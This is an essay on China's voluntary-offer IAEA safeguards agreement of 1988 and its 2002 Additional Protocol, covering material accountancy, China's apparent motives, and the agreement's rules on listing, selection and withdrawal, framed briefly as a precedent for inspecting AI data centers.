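# China's Voluntary IAEA Safeguards and Additional Protocol, and What They Suggest About Inspection of AI Data Centers

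## Nuclear safeguards and why nuclear-weapon states volunteered for them

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. It does not require them to let international inspectors into their nuclear plants, but all five have signed agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that open some or all of their civilian facilities to inspection. China signed its agreement in 1988 and brought a supplement to it, called an Additional Protocol, into force in March 2002. These agreements are relevant to AI governance because AI data centers are dual-use, meaning they can serve civilian and military purposes, and any scheme to inspect them would need the consent of powerful states that nobody can compel.

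### What safeguards check

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has two jobs under its statute that are in tension. It must spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and ensure, as far as it can, that the help it gives or supervises does not serve military ends. It does the second job through safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in the place and use the state has declared. The standard agreement text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), defines the aim as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or to unknown purposes. The risk of early detection should also deter states from attempting diversion.

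The core of the method is bookkeeping, or material accountancy. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. Its books should then show 520 kg. The operator takes a physical inventory, inspectors make measurements of their own, and the count comes to 518 kg. The missing 2 kg is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − physical count

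Losses and production inside the plant enter the sum in the same way as shipments and receipts.

The significance of a 2 kg difference depends on the plant. Where the material comes as countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and the operator should investigate any other figure, even if the cause may only be an accounting mistake. Where a plant handles powder, liquid or gas, some difference is normal because every measurement has an error. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* describes how the errors in each term of the sum combine into an uncertainty for the whole balance. A 2 kg gap is unremarkable if that uncertainty is 3 kg, but the operator should explain it if the uncertainty is half a kilogram. Large plants are hard to safeguard because even a one percent error on a tonne of plutonium is 10 kg. The IAEA therefore adds seals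 and cameras, which help show whether anyone has moved material between counts.

The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA, which checks the reports against plant records and its own measurements. In routine inspections, IAEA staff may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance, where material can best be measured or watched. These checks test whether the state's accounts are correct, but they are a much weaker test of whether the accounts are complete, as became clear in 1991.

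### Two classes of state and a complaint about fairness

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and treats every other country as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, but it does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards at home. It also bars every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to the material there.

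The asymmetry followed from the purpose of the treaty, which was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Checking that American uranium had not gone into American weapons would not have served that purpose, since the United States could make weapons legally. But the countries giving up the right to make nuclear weapons saw that their power companies and fuel manufacturers would have inspectors on the premises, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would not.

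West Germany, Japan and Italy were prominent among the objectors. In *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), von Baeckmann, then an adviser to the IAEA's safeguards chief, recalled that the industrialized countries had feared inspection would cost their firms money and raise the risk of industrial espionage, exposing proprietary technology and the terms of confidential contracts. An Australian diplomatic report of the period, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, records an ambassador's assurance that the espionage issue was dead, but also a contradictory statement that German industry still considered it a major concern in making and processing fuel. West German opposition probably had political and military roots as well as commercial ones. The commercial concerns, however, led to a demand that the nuclear powers could meet. According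 to an IAEA account of the negotiations, the objectors insisted that if their own civilian plants were to be open to inspection, the nuclear powers' civilian plants should be too.

President Lyndon Johnson answered on 2 December 1967, in a speech marking 25 years since the first sustained fission reaction. He said that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Two days later a British minister made a similar offer in the House of Commons.

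These offers did not make inspection any cheaper or less intrusive for a German fuel plant. They promised that an American or British competitor could face the same inspectors, which met the complaint about unequal treatment and left the complaint about inspection itself where it was. The British government said as much in the preamble to its agreement, where it gave its purpose as showing other states that they "would not be placed at a commercial disadvantage". The American, French and Soviet preambles likewise give the encouragement of others as the motive. (China's reasons, two decades later, were partly its own.)

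Von Baeckmann had no doubt that the nuclear-weapon states' offers helped persuade certain countries to accept safeguards, and he cited the declaration that West Germany made when it signed the treaty. As an IAEA official, he had some interest in that conclusion, but the German declaration is evidence from the time. He also wrote that safeguards in nuclear-weapon states do not contribute directly to non-proliferation. They cover a small fraction of the material there, and the state can remove even that by giving notice. The practical gains he listed were more modest: training for inspectors, a way to corroborate shipments between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, and new techniques, including a quick test for highly enriched uranium that the IAEA developed at a British enrichment plant.

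The inspections never came close to what Johnson had promised. Early discussions assumed that the IAEA would spend a fifth to a third of the effort that full safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states would take, but it never reached that level. In 1986 it spent about 900 person-days inspecting nine facilities in the four nuclear-weapon states that then had agreements, compared with about 7,400 person-days in non-nuclear-weapon states. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) explains that the main reason was money, since safeguards are expensive and checking one more plant in a country that makes weapons anyway usually reveals little or nothing. After 1993 the IAEA calculated that covering every civilian nuclear activity in the five states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. Under Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general until 2009, the policy was to add inspections in these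 states only if they had a specific benefit or a member state would pay for them.

Hibbs also points out that safeguards would be much more valuable if they covered all civilian material in a nuclear-weapon state, because they could then show that none of it was going to the military. Partial coverage cannot show this, however careful the inspections are.

### Three kinds of agreement

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards agreements. Under such an agreement, the IAEA has both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control, so the state cannot choose which plants to include. The only exception is for material in non-explosive military uses, such as naval reactors. To use it, the state must notify the IAEA, agree with it on arrangements for the period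 without safeguards, and return the material to safeguards when it goes back to peaceful use.

Item-specific agreements are older and narrower than comprehensive ones. They follow rules that the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees its work, first approved in 1965. Typically, a country buys a reactor and the supplier insists on safeguards. The agreement then covers that reactor, its fuel and the plutonium that forms in it, but a second reactor that the country built itself can remain outside. The country promises not to use the covered items for any military purpose, a stricter promise than in a comprehensive agreement, which rules out only nuclear explosives. The IAEA applies item-specific agreements in India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which has joined the NPT.

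The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements. Most of the text follows the comprehensive model, so a plant's accounts, reports and measurements are much the same under either type of agreement. The main difference is in who decides the coverage. The state lists the facilities or material it is willing to offer, and the IAEA applies safeguards only at the facilities it selects from that list. The state may also withdraw material if it gives notice beforehand. Because of that right, inspectors cannot verify that material never goes to weapons, as they do under comprehensive agreements. They instead verify that nobody has removed it from safeguards except in the ways the agreement allows.

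The offers vary in breadth. Britain and the United States offered everything without direct national security significance. France offered the material it chose to designate, and the Soviet Union offered a list of several power stations and research reactors. Hibbs considers China's agreement, like the French and Soviet ones, more restrictive than the British and American ones.

The IAEA limits its annual findings for the five nuclear-weapon states to "selected facilities". For 2024 it concluded that nuclear material in those facilities had remained in peaceful activities, apart from permitted withdrawals, and it drew no conclusion about the rest of the states' civilian nuclear industry. By contrast, the *EU Statement on Agenda Item 5c* (2026) reports that the IAEA has reached its "broader conclusion", a finding that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, for 75 states. A state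 needs both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol to receive this conclusion.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement in force from 1972. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had broken the agreement by building undeclared nuclear facilities, which the IAEA had missed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) pairs this with a second failure, in North Korea, where the IAEA found in 1992 that the government had diverted plutonium at a declared reactor and hidden the work during inspections. The Iraqi case exposed the deeper flaw, because accountancy cannot reveal material that never entered the accounts, and routine inspectors had no right to go beyond their strategic points. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but only after consulting the state, and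 it needed the state's agreement for the extra access. The IAEA responded with a reform plan called Programme 93+2. Some of the measures needed legal authority that existing agreements did not give, so on 15 May 1997 the Board of Governors approved a standard text to supply it, the model Additional Protocol.

Under the model text, a state reports much more, including its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research (even when no nuclear material is involved), every building on a nuclear site, and its exports of specialized equipment. Inspectors also gain complementary access, the right to visit places beyond the points routine inspections cover. They can go anywhere on a nuclear site to check that nothing undeclared is there, and to other locations to settle a question about the state's reports. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site for another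 inspection. They can look around, take environmental samples (swabs that may pick up traces of past nuclear work), and use radiation detectors. The IAEA may not use this right "mechanistically or systematically" to verify everything a state has reported. The state can ask for managed access, such as keeping commercially sensitive equipment out of view, as long as inspectors can still do what they need to rule out undeclared activity.

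None of this fits a nuclear-weapon state very well, since searching for hidden weapons work makes little sense in a country that may lawfully do such work. The Board therefore asked each nuclear-weapon state to identify the measures it thought would help non-proliferation and fit its duty under the NPT not to help others get nuclear weapons. A state with a comprehensive agreement that concludes a Protocol, by contrast, must accept the whole model text. The nuclear-weapon states' Protocols differ widely. The American one stays close to the model but excludes activities with direct national security significance. The British and French ones apply where an activity has some link to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the Russian and Chinese ones provide for reports but no physical access.

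The United States signed first of the five, in June 1998, but was the last to bring its Protocol into force, more than ten years later. China signed on the last day of 1998, after the United States, France and Britain, but its Protocol was the first to enter into force, two years before the next. The table is ordered by when the Protocols entered into force. Its dates come mainly from two IAEA status lists, *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) and *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Britain appears twice because it replaced both its safeguards agreement and its Protocol when it left Euratom, the European nuclear body that had been a party to the originals.

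| State | Voluntary-offer agreement signed | Agreement in force | Additional Protocol signed | Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Sept. 1988 | 18 Sept. 1989 | 31 Dec. 1998 | 28 March 2002 |
| France | July 1978 | 12 Sept. 1981 | 22 Sept. 1998 | 30 April 2004 |
| United Kingdom (original) | 1976 | Aug. 1978 | 22 Sept. 1998 | 30 April 2004 |
| Russia (agreement signed by the Soviet Union) | Feb. 1985 | 10 June 1985 | 22 March 2000 | 16 Oct. 2007 |
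| United States | Nov. 1977 | 9 Dec. 1980 | 12 June 1998 | 6 Jan. 2009 |
| United Kingdom (replacement) | 7 June 2018 | 31 Dec. 2020 | 7 June 2018 | 31 Dec. 2020 |

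## Why China made the offer and signed the Protocol, 1984 to 2002

China was at first hostile to the NPT. In 1968 the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called the treaty "a big nuclear collusion" between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), China objected that the treaty bound countries without nuclear weapons but left the superpowers free to enlarge their arsenals. Chinese leaders thought those arsenals drove other countries to want the bomb, so superpower disarmament had to come first. A 1963 government statement had gone further, arguing that peace would be safer if more socialist countries had nuclear weapons. In practice China was more careful, and reportedly turned down requests for weapons help from Egypt and Libya.

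By the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping wanted foreign technology and steady relations with Washington. Signing the NPT would have broken too openly with Mao's line, but a country could join the IAEA without signing the treaty, and China did so on 1 January 1984. It promised to export nuclear goods only for peaceful purposes, to require buyers to accept safeguards, and to forbid them from passing the goods on without Chinese consent. It had refused to require safeguards as recently as 1982.

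### From the offer to the Protocol

In September 1984 a Chinese minister addressed the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, for the first time. The minister repeated the promise about exports but did not offer to open any sites in China to inspection. Kan and Holt (2007), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, a report for the US Congress, note that China was then the only nuclear-weapon state without an arrangement for such inspections.

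A year later, on 24 September 1985, the Chinese delegate, Zhou Ping, told the conference that China would place "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under safeguards "at an appropriate time". The speech named no plants, and it surprised the other delegates, according to a Los Angeles Times report, *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. Inspectors had first visited Soviet facilities the month before, which left China as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had submitted no facilities for inspection. China signed a safeguards agreement in September 1988, and it entered into force a year later.

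Over the following decade China made a series of promises about its nuclear trade. In a letter of 15 November 1991, which the IAEA published as *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991), it undertook to report its exports and imports of nuclear material. The promise covered trade with non-nuclear-weapon states above one effective kilogram, a unit that weights material by its usefulness for weapons. In 1993 China extended the reports to all the nuclear material it traded and to its exports of nuclear equipment. (The Foreign Ministry's own chronologies disagree about the months. Its *Fact Sheet* (2004) puts the two promises in September 1991 and February 1993, while its *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) has November 1991 and July 1993. The date on the letter supports the later document on the first promise.)

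China joined the NPT on 9 March 1992. In May 1996 it pledged not to assist any foreign nuclear facility outside safeguards through exports, technical cooperation or staff exchanges. In October 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting countries that keeps a list of nuclear goods whose sale requires safeguards. It signed its Additional Protocol on 31 December 1998 and brought it into force on 28 March 2002.

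The promises China made between 1991 and 1997 concerned what it bought and sold, so none of them let an inspector into a Chinese plant. Only the 1988 agreement allowed inspection inside the country. China may therefore have had quite different reasons for restraining its exports than for accepting inspection.

### The nuclear agreement with the United States

For most of this period China was also trying to get access to American reactors. Under US law, American companies can export reactors only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The two governments began talks on an agreement in 1981, but the United States suspended them the next year because China was selling nuclear material without safeguards to countries such as Argentina and South Africa. The talks resumed in July 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched officials initial the text in Beijing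 in April 1984. Reports then emerged that Chinese scientists had visited Kahuta, the enrichment plant at the center of Pakistan's weapons program, and that China might have given Pakistan a bomb design. The administration delayed the agreement while it sought firmer assurances, and the two governments signed it on 23 July 1985.

The United States had asked for IAEA safeguards on whatever American companies supplied. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, wrote that the Chinese "adamantly refused". Under Article 8 of the agreement, bilateral safeguards "are not required" between two nuclear-weapon states, and the governments would instead arrange visits and exchanges of information through diplomatic channels. In June 1987, they initialed a memorandum with the details.

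According to Clinton (1998), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, the memorandum allowed the United States to obtain the information it needed to keep an inventory of everything it had supplied, including where each item was, how the facilities were operating, and the quantity, physical form and isotopic composition of the nuclear material. American officials could visit to confirm how China was using the items, as long as the items remained in the country. Kan and Holt add that the memorandum called for annual visits to reactors. If a discrepancy appeared, the two sides would consult about adding or reducing visits.

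These visits would cover only what the United States had supplied, but China could not choose which of those items the Americans tracked. Under its offer to the IAEA, by contrast, China would write the list of facilities itself.

Representative Edward Markey led the objections in Congress. He complained that the agreement guaranteed neither safeguards nor a clear American veto over reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. It also troubled him that China's assurances about Pakistan were oral. The US negotiator, Richard Kennedy, had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy, and by Markey's account the Chinese officials had nodded at the document without signing it. Markey also pointed out that Britain, a nuclear-weapon state and a close ally, had accepted safeguards on American supplies. He asked how the United States could hold Pakistan or India to strict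 terms if China got easier ones.

Representative Stephen Solarz replied that China could help other countries build weapons with or without American technology, so the United States would lose little by approving the agreement and might draw China toward the rules. His colleague William Broomfield noted that China already had the bomb, which weakened the case for safeguards as a check on China's own arsenal. But Markey's worry about the precedent did not depend on what China might do with a few American reactors.

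Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 with conditions. Before any export, the president had to certify three things:

- The visits and exchanges of information were designed to be effective in ensuring peaceful use.
- China had supplied more information about its non-proliferation policy and was not in breach of a US law against nuclear exports to countries that spread nuclear weapons.
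- A clause about considering certain Chinese requests "favorably", reprocessing among them, did not bind the United States to agree.

The agreement formally took effect on 30 December 1985, but neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certification. After the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation. It also required a further certification that China had given clear assurances that it was not helping, and would not help, any non-nuclear-weapon state get nuclear explosives.

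President Bill Clinton made the certification on 12 January 1998, and the agreement became usable when the congressional review period ended on 18 March. By then, years of American leverage had produced many promises about Chinese exports. China had given the pledge of May 1996 and issued regulations that required licenses for nuclear exports and limited the trade to government-designated firms. It had joined the Zangger Committee two weeks before President Jiang Zemin's summit with Clinton in October 1997, and had promised in a confidential letter to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. But it had not accepted IAEA safeguards on American equipment. The visits Clinton certified for checking that equipment inside China were still those in the 1987 memorandum, which the two governments did not sign until May 1998.

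### Testing the explanations against the dates

If China acted to get American technology or to escape American penalties, its steps should have come mostly when the United States had something to give or withhold. The table lists each step with the state of US nuclear trade at the time.

| Step | Date | US nuclear trade with China |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the IAEA | 1 Jan. 1984 | Agreement under negotiation |
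| Announces the offer | 24 Sept. 1985 | Agreement before Congress |
| Signs the voluntary-offer agreement | Sept. 1988 | Blocked, no certification |
| Promises to report nuclear trade | 15 Nov. 1991 | Suspended after Tiananmen |
| Joins the NPT | 9 March 1992 | Suspended |
| Widens its reports | 1993 | Suspended |
| Pledges no help to unsafeguarded facilities | May 1996 | Suspended, with new sanctions under discussion |
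| Joins the Zangger Committee | 16 Oct. 1997 | Certification in prospect |
| Signs the Protocol | 31 Dec. 1998 | Open since March |
| Brings the Protocol into force | 28 March 2002 | Open |

The explanation that China wanted **access to foreign reactors** fits 1984 and 1985 well. According to Medeiros, energy shortages were leaving factories idle, and China wanted 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but could not design or manufacture the plants alone. Its nuclear industry, with 100,000 to 150,000 people, had worked almost entirely for the military and now had to find civilian business. The government also put the Ministry of Nuclear Industry, rather than the Foreign Ministry, in charge of dealings with the IAEA, so the ministry that stood to gain most from foreign reactors handled safeguards.

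The offer is also directly linked to Congress. In December 1983 three senators had urged the administration to get China to commit to placing its civilian nuclear activities under safeguards, on the same terms the United States had accepted. China announced its offer while Congress was reviewing the agreement, four days after Markey introduced a resolution asking Reagan to resubmit it. The date proves little by itself, because the General Conference was meeting that week anyway. If China meant the offer to satisfy Congress, it failed, since two weeks later Senator John Glenn introduced a bill requiring verification modeled on IAEA safeguards.

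The 1988 signature is harder to explain this way, because American trade was blocked and Reagan was not about to certify. But French, West German, Japanese and Soviet suppliers had also been competing for Chinese orders, and Western diplomats in Vienna had seen the 1985 offer as a way to build confidence in a country with large nuclear power plans. China may have signed to reassure suppliers in general. By the late 1990s the American market mattered even less. Gill and Medeiros report in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, based on interviews in Beijing, that China's nuclear industry did not push hard for the US agreement because it could already get technology from Russia, France and Canada.

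**American pressure.** Medeiros argues, here and in his book *Reluctant Restraint*, that US incentives and threats played a large and lasting part in changing Chinese policy. The evidence for this is good on exports. In early 1996, news reports disclosed that a Chinese state company had sold 5,000 ring magnets, parts for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani weapons laboratory. The US government suspended export financing for deals in China and considered sanctions. In May it announced that it would not impose them, citing China's new pledge on unsafeguarded facilities.

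China's nuclear dealings with Iran followed a similar pattern. China dropped the sale of a small research reactor in 1992, just before Congress voted on whether to attach conditions to its normal trade status. It suspended the sale of two power reactors in 1995 and agreed to cancel a uranium conversion plant as part of the 1997 summit deal. The IAEA had found no breach of the NPT by Iran at the time, so Washington was asking for more than the treaty required. This distinction is central to Frieman's *China, Arms Control, and Non-Proliferation*, which argues that China did not always meet American expectations but that its performance was acceptable by international standards.

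Pressure over Pakistan and Iran concerned exports, and it is a much weaker explanation for the Protocol. China signed nine months after the US agreement became usable, when Washington had already given up its main inducement. The Department of Energy was still holding up some technology licenses, but that dispute concerned the transfer of American technology to third countries. Medeiros also finds that American missile defense plans had been pushing China away from arms control agreements. If relations with Washington had been the deciding factor, China would have been unlikely to bring the Protocol into force in 2002.

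**Reputation.** Gill and Medeiros link China's accession to the NPT to its effort to restore its standing after Tiananmen. Their strongest evidence comes from the treaty banning nuclear tests. After France finished testing in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen aid grants, and Central Asian neighbors were protesting. China signed the ban that year despite deep reservations among its weapons scientists, so concern for its image could evidently outweigh a military disadvantage.

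The promise to report nuclear trade may have a similar origin. Early in 1991, American satellites spotted a reactor in the Algerian desert that China had been building for three years without the IAEA's knowledge. China said it had made the deal in 1983, before it joined the IAEA, so it had no duty to involve inspectors. Algeria agreed in May to accept safeguards on the reactor, and China's letter to the IAEA followed in November. The letter covered only nuclear material, but China's broader 1993 promise also covered equipment, which makes up most of a reactor sale. The timing suggests that China was responding to embarrassment over the reactor, though no published document confirms this.

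Concern for reputation also fits both of China's decisions about safeguards at home. In 1985 China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states without a safeguards offer. In 1998 it signed its Protocol within months of the United States, Britain and France, and its Foreign Ministry later told an NPT conference that China had been the first nuclear-weapon state to put a Protocol into effect. But concern for reputation can be made to fit almost any concession in hindsight, and China had also been the only one of the five without an offer at the 1984 General Conference, yet did not make one then.

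**Learning.** The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston posed the underlying question in the title of a 1996 article, "Learning versus adaptation". A government learns if it comes to believe that the spread of nuclear weapons endangers it, and adapts if it changes its tactics but keeps its old goals. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, testimony by a staff member of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, leans toward learning and credits China's growing recognition of the dangers.

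Learning cannot explain the 1985 offer, because China had hardly any officials who could have done the learning. The Foreign Ministry had set up a small disarmament division only in 1982, and none of its disarmament experts took part in the talks with the United States. According to Medeiros, no Chinese official had particular expertise in nuclear non-proliferation in the early and mid-1980s. By 1997 the ministry had a full arms control department, one of whose four divisions handled nuclear issues, and scientists and military researchers elsewhere in the government were working on the subject.

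These people could well have shaped the Protocol and the export rules of the late 1990s. But China's early commitments may also have produced the experts, since Gill and Medeiros observe that China's growing part in arms control created the demand for specialists. In that case, China made those commitments for other reasons, and the experts later found it natural to add more.

**The offer and the Protocol demanded little of China.** Medeiros remarks that the 1985 offer was probably "cost-free" for China. It would choose the facilities, and it had little civilian nuclear industry to choose from. The Protocol gave inspectors no physical access, and China had already been reporting its nuclear trade for five years when it signed. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes a harsher version of the argument from Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, who accuses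 China of "free-riding at the world's expense" in its arms control and non-proliferation policies.

These steps placed little burden on China, which helps to explain why nobody in Beijing stopped them. It does not explain why anyone proposed them, or why China waited until 1985 to make an offer that would have been no more burdensome in 1984. But with so little burden, the motive need not have been strong. Modest gains in reputation, together with the hope of foreign reactors in the 1980s, would have been enough, and the dates fit that combination better than any single explanation. The export pledges were a heavier burden, since they cost China sales and strained its ties with Pakistan and Iran, and the Americans had to push for them.

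The Chinese government's internal records on these decisions are closed, so this remains an inference from timing. Medeiros interviewed Chinese officials he could not name, and much of the evidence on the negotiations comes from American officials and documents. Such sources are useful for establishing what Washington demanded and what China did next, but they probably would not cover an argument inside the Ministry of Nuclear Industry about how to reassure French suppliers. It is still unclear who first proposed the 1985 offer, whether they had Congress in mind, whether the military objected, and why China took more than three years to bring into force a Protocol that required so little of it.

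## How the 1988 agreement works: listing, inspection and withdrawal

China and the IAEA signed their safeguards agreement in Vienna on 20 September 1988. The IAEA published it a year later as information circular 369, so specialists usually call it INFCIRC/369. The original is in Chinese, and the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988* (1989) is the French translation. The first 26 of its 90 articles set out what each side may and must do. The rest contain the procedures and end with a long article of definitions.

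The negotiators drew on the Soviet agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985), which has the same article numbers and nearly the same wording. Several of the differences come from China's situation in 1988. China had not joined the NPT, so its preamble does not mention the treaty, whereas the Soviet preamble begins with it. China's preamble records its declarations that it does not favor or encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, that it will require safeguards on its nuclear exports, and that it will use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes. It gives the promotion of peaceful nuclear energy as the reason for the offer and does not mention encouraging other countries to accept safeguards.

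The agreements also differ in Article 3. The Soviet Union accepted the same procedures that the IAEA uses on similar material in non-nuclear-weapon states, while China accepted only the procedures written into its own agreement. This hardly mattered in 1988, because China's procedures were close copies of the ones used in those states. But if the IAEA later adopted tougher methods there, the Soviet wording would give it grounds to use them in Soviet plants too. In China it would have to rely on a narrower clause, which lets inspectors use other objective methods that have proved technically feasible.

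### Listing and selection

When the agreement took effect in September 1989, China had to give the IAEA a list of peaceful nuclear facilities. Article 1 leaves the list entirely to China, which may add or delete facilities as it sees fit. The agreement does not require a minimum number or particular types of facility, and it does not define "peaceful". China must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in the facilities it lists.

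Under Article 2, the IAEA then picks facilities from the list. An offered facility becomes a selected facility as soon as China receives the IAEA's notice. China cannot veto the choice, but it can respond by taking the facility off the list. The IAEA can also drop a facility by notifying China.

The IAEA has a right to apply safeguards at the offered facilities but no general obligation to do so. Von Baeckmann noted that the earlier British and French agreements gave the IAEA both a right and an obligation, while the American and Soviet ones gave it only a right. China's agreement follows the Soviet wording. The IAEA could therefore select none of the listed plants without breaking the agreement, unless China had asked for safeguards that it owed to a foreign supplier.

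Writing shortly before China signed, von Baeckmann also described how the IAEA chose which plants to inspect in the other four states. Much of the inspection effort went to plants where another agreement required safeguards. The IAEA also looked for plants with advanced designs on which inspectors could train, and for plants in industries with strong international competition. It rotated among similar plants where it could, so that no operator carried the burden alone, and it tried to keep costs down. The preamble to China's agreement also calls for the IAEA to spend no more on the agreement than its purpose requires.

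Only the material inside a selected facility is under safeguards. Suppose the IAEA selects an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, but not the factory that turns the enriched uranium into fuel. The uranium leaves safeguards when a truck takes it from one to the other. Under a comprehensive agreement both plants would be under safeguards, as would the reactor that burned the fuel and the pond that held it afterwards. (Neither type of agreement applies accountancy to mines or ore mills. It starts once the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment.)

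### Withdrawal

China can take material out of a selected facility, or take the whole facility off the list. To withdraw material, it notifies the IAEA in advance, naming the facility, the date, and the quantity and composition of the material. Under Article 35, safeguards end when the material leaves. To remove a selected facility under Article 34, China must give the same details for all the material inside it, and safeguards end on the date China specifies. If the IAEA has not selected the facility, China must give only the facility's name and the date of removal.

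China must give advance notice of a withdrawal except in "exceptional circumstances", which the agreement does not define. The agreement also sets no minimum notice period, so an hour's notice would seem to meet the requirement. China does not need the IAEA's consent, and it does not have to give a reason, name the destination or promise to keep the material out of weapons.

A non-nuclear-weapon state that wants uranium for a submarine reactor has much less freedom. It must agree on arrangements with the IAEA, make clear that it will not use the uranium in explosives while safeguards do not apply, and keep the IAEA informed of the total amount outside safeguards.

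China's notice gives inspectors an amount to check. Suppose a selected plant holds 40 tonnes of enriched uranium and China gives notice that it is withdrawing 5. At the next physical inventory, inspectors should find 35 tonnes, after allowing for other receipts and shipments. If they find 34, and their measurements are accurate to within a few kilograms, somebody has removed a tonne without notice or made a serious accounting mistake. The inspections exist mainly to detect such gaps.

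Material can also leave safeguards in more routine ways. Safeguards end when the IAEA determines that material has been used up or diluted so far that it has no further nuclear use. China and the IAEA can agree to end safeguards on uranium used in alloys or ceramics. At China's request, the IAEA must exempt small amounts, such as up to a kilogram of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium in the whole country. Comprehensive agreements contain all of these rules too.

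Exports are a special case because the material may come under safeguards again abroad. Before exporting more than one effective kilogram from a selected facility to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful use, China normally tells the IAEA at least ten days ahead. It also reports imports into a selected facility if the material was under safeguards in the exporting country. China's 1991 promise to report its nuclear trade went further because it applied whether or not the IAEA had selected the facility involved.

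### Safeguards owed to foreign suppliers

A country selling nuclear material or equipment to China may insist on IAEA safeguards as a condition of sale. Article 22 lets China meet that condition through the 1988 agreement. China notifies the IAEA of its agreement with the supplier, and if China asks, the IAEA must apply safeguards to the material concerned.

Article 22 also lets China substitute equivalent material. Suppose a foreign company supplies 10 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent. China can place that uranium under safeguards, or it can place 10 tonnes of its own 4 percent uranium under safeguards and use the foreign uranium elsewhere. The article requires only that the material under safeguards always be at least equivalent, in quantity and composition, to what the supplier's agreement would cover. The four earlier voluntary-offer agreements have a similar rule.

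The agreement's only real limit on withdrawal is that China must replace any uranium it withdraws if it has promised a supplier to keep that uranium under safeguards. If China had 10 tonnes under safeguards, all covered by such a promise, it could withdraw 3 tonnes only by substituting 3 equivalent tonnes. The supplier can set stricter terms in its own contract, including a ban on substitution.

*Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards*, by Wang and Xu, two lawyers at the Zhong Lun firm in Beijing, describes the steps on the Chinese side. The importing company first gets consent from the plant that will use the goods and from the authority above it. The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence then has to approve. Finally, the China Atomic Energy Agency undertakes in writing to put the facility on the safeguards list. The contract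 usually restricts the goods, and any related technology, to facilities that China has offered to the IAEA.

According to Wang and Xu, the need to offer a facility usually arises from imports of this kind. They say supplier countries typically ask for no such commitment from China, because it is a nuclear-weapon state, unless they are selling more sensitive items and technologies. They advise Chinese companies to compare a supplier's terms with what the two governments have agreed, in case the supplier is asking for too much. In their account, the list grows largely in response to particular deals, and the defense industry regulator approves additions.

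In 1985 the United States accepted diplomatic visits in place of safeguards, but its terms with China later came to depend on safeguards in at least one respect. Nikitin and Kerr's 2015 edition of Kan and Holt's report for Congress describes a replacement agreement that President Barack Obama submitted that April. The agreement would let China reprocess material subject to American conditions only at safeguarded facilities, so China would have to keep a reprocessing plant under safeguards to use that permission.

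### Termination, breach and disputes

The agreement has no end date. Under Article 26, either side can terminate it on six months' notice if, after consulting the other, it judges for itself that the agreement can no longer serve its purpose. A comprehensive agreement, by contrast, lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT, and the Soviet agreement combined the two rules. China kept the 1988 text when it joined the NPT in 1992. The only later addition listed on the IAEA's *Agreement of 20 September 1988* page is the Additional Protocol.

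China would have little reason to terminate the agreement to escape inspection, because it could remove every facility from the list much faster. Termination matters more to foreign suppliers, whose material could lose its safeguards. Article 22, which has no counterpart in the Soviet agreement, lets China ask the IAEA to arrange for safeguards on that material to continue. This helps suppliers only if China makes the request, but a supplier's contract could require China to do so.

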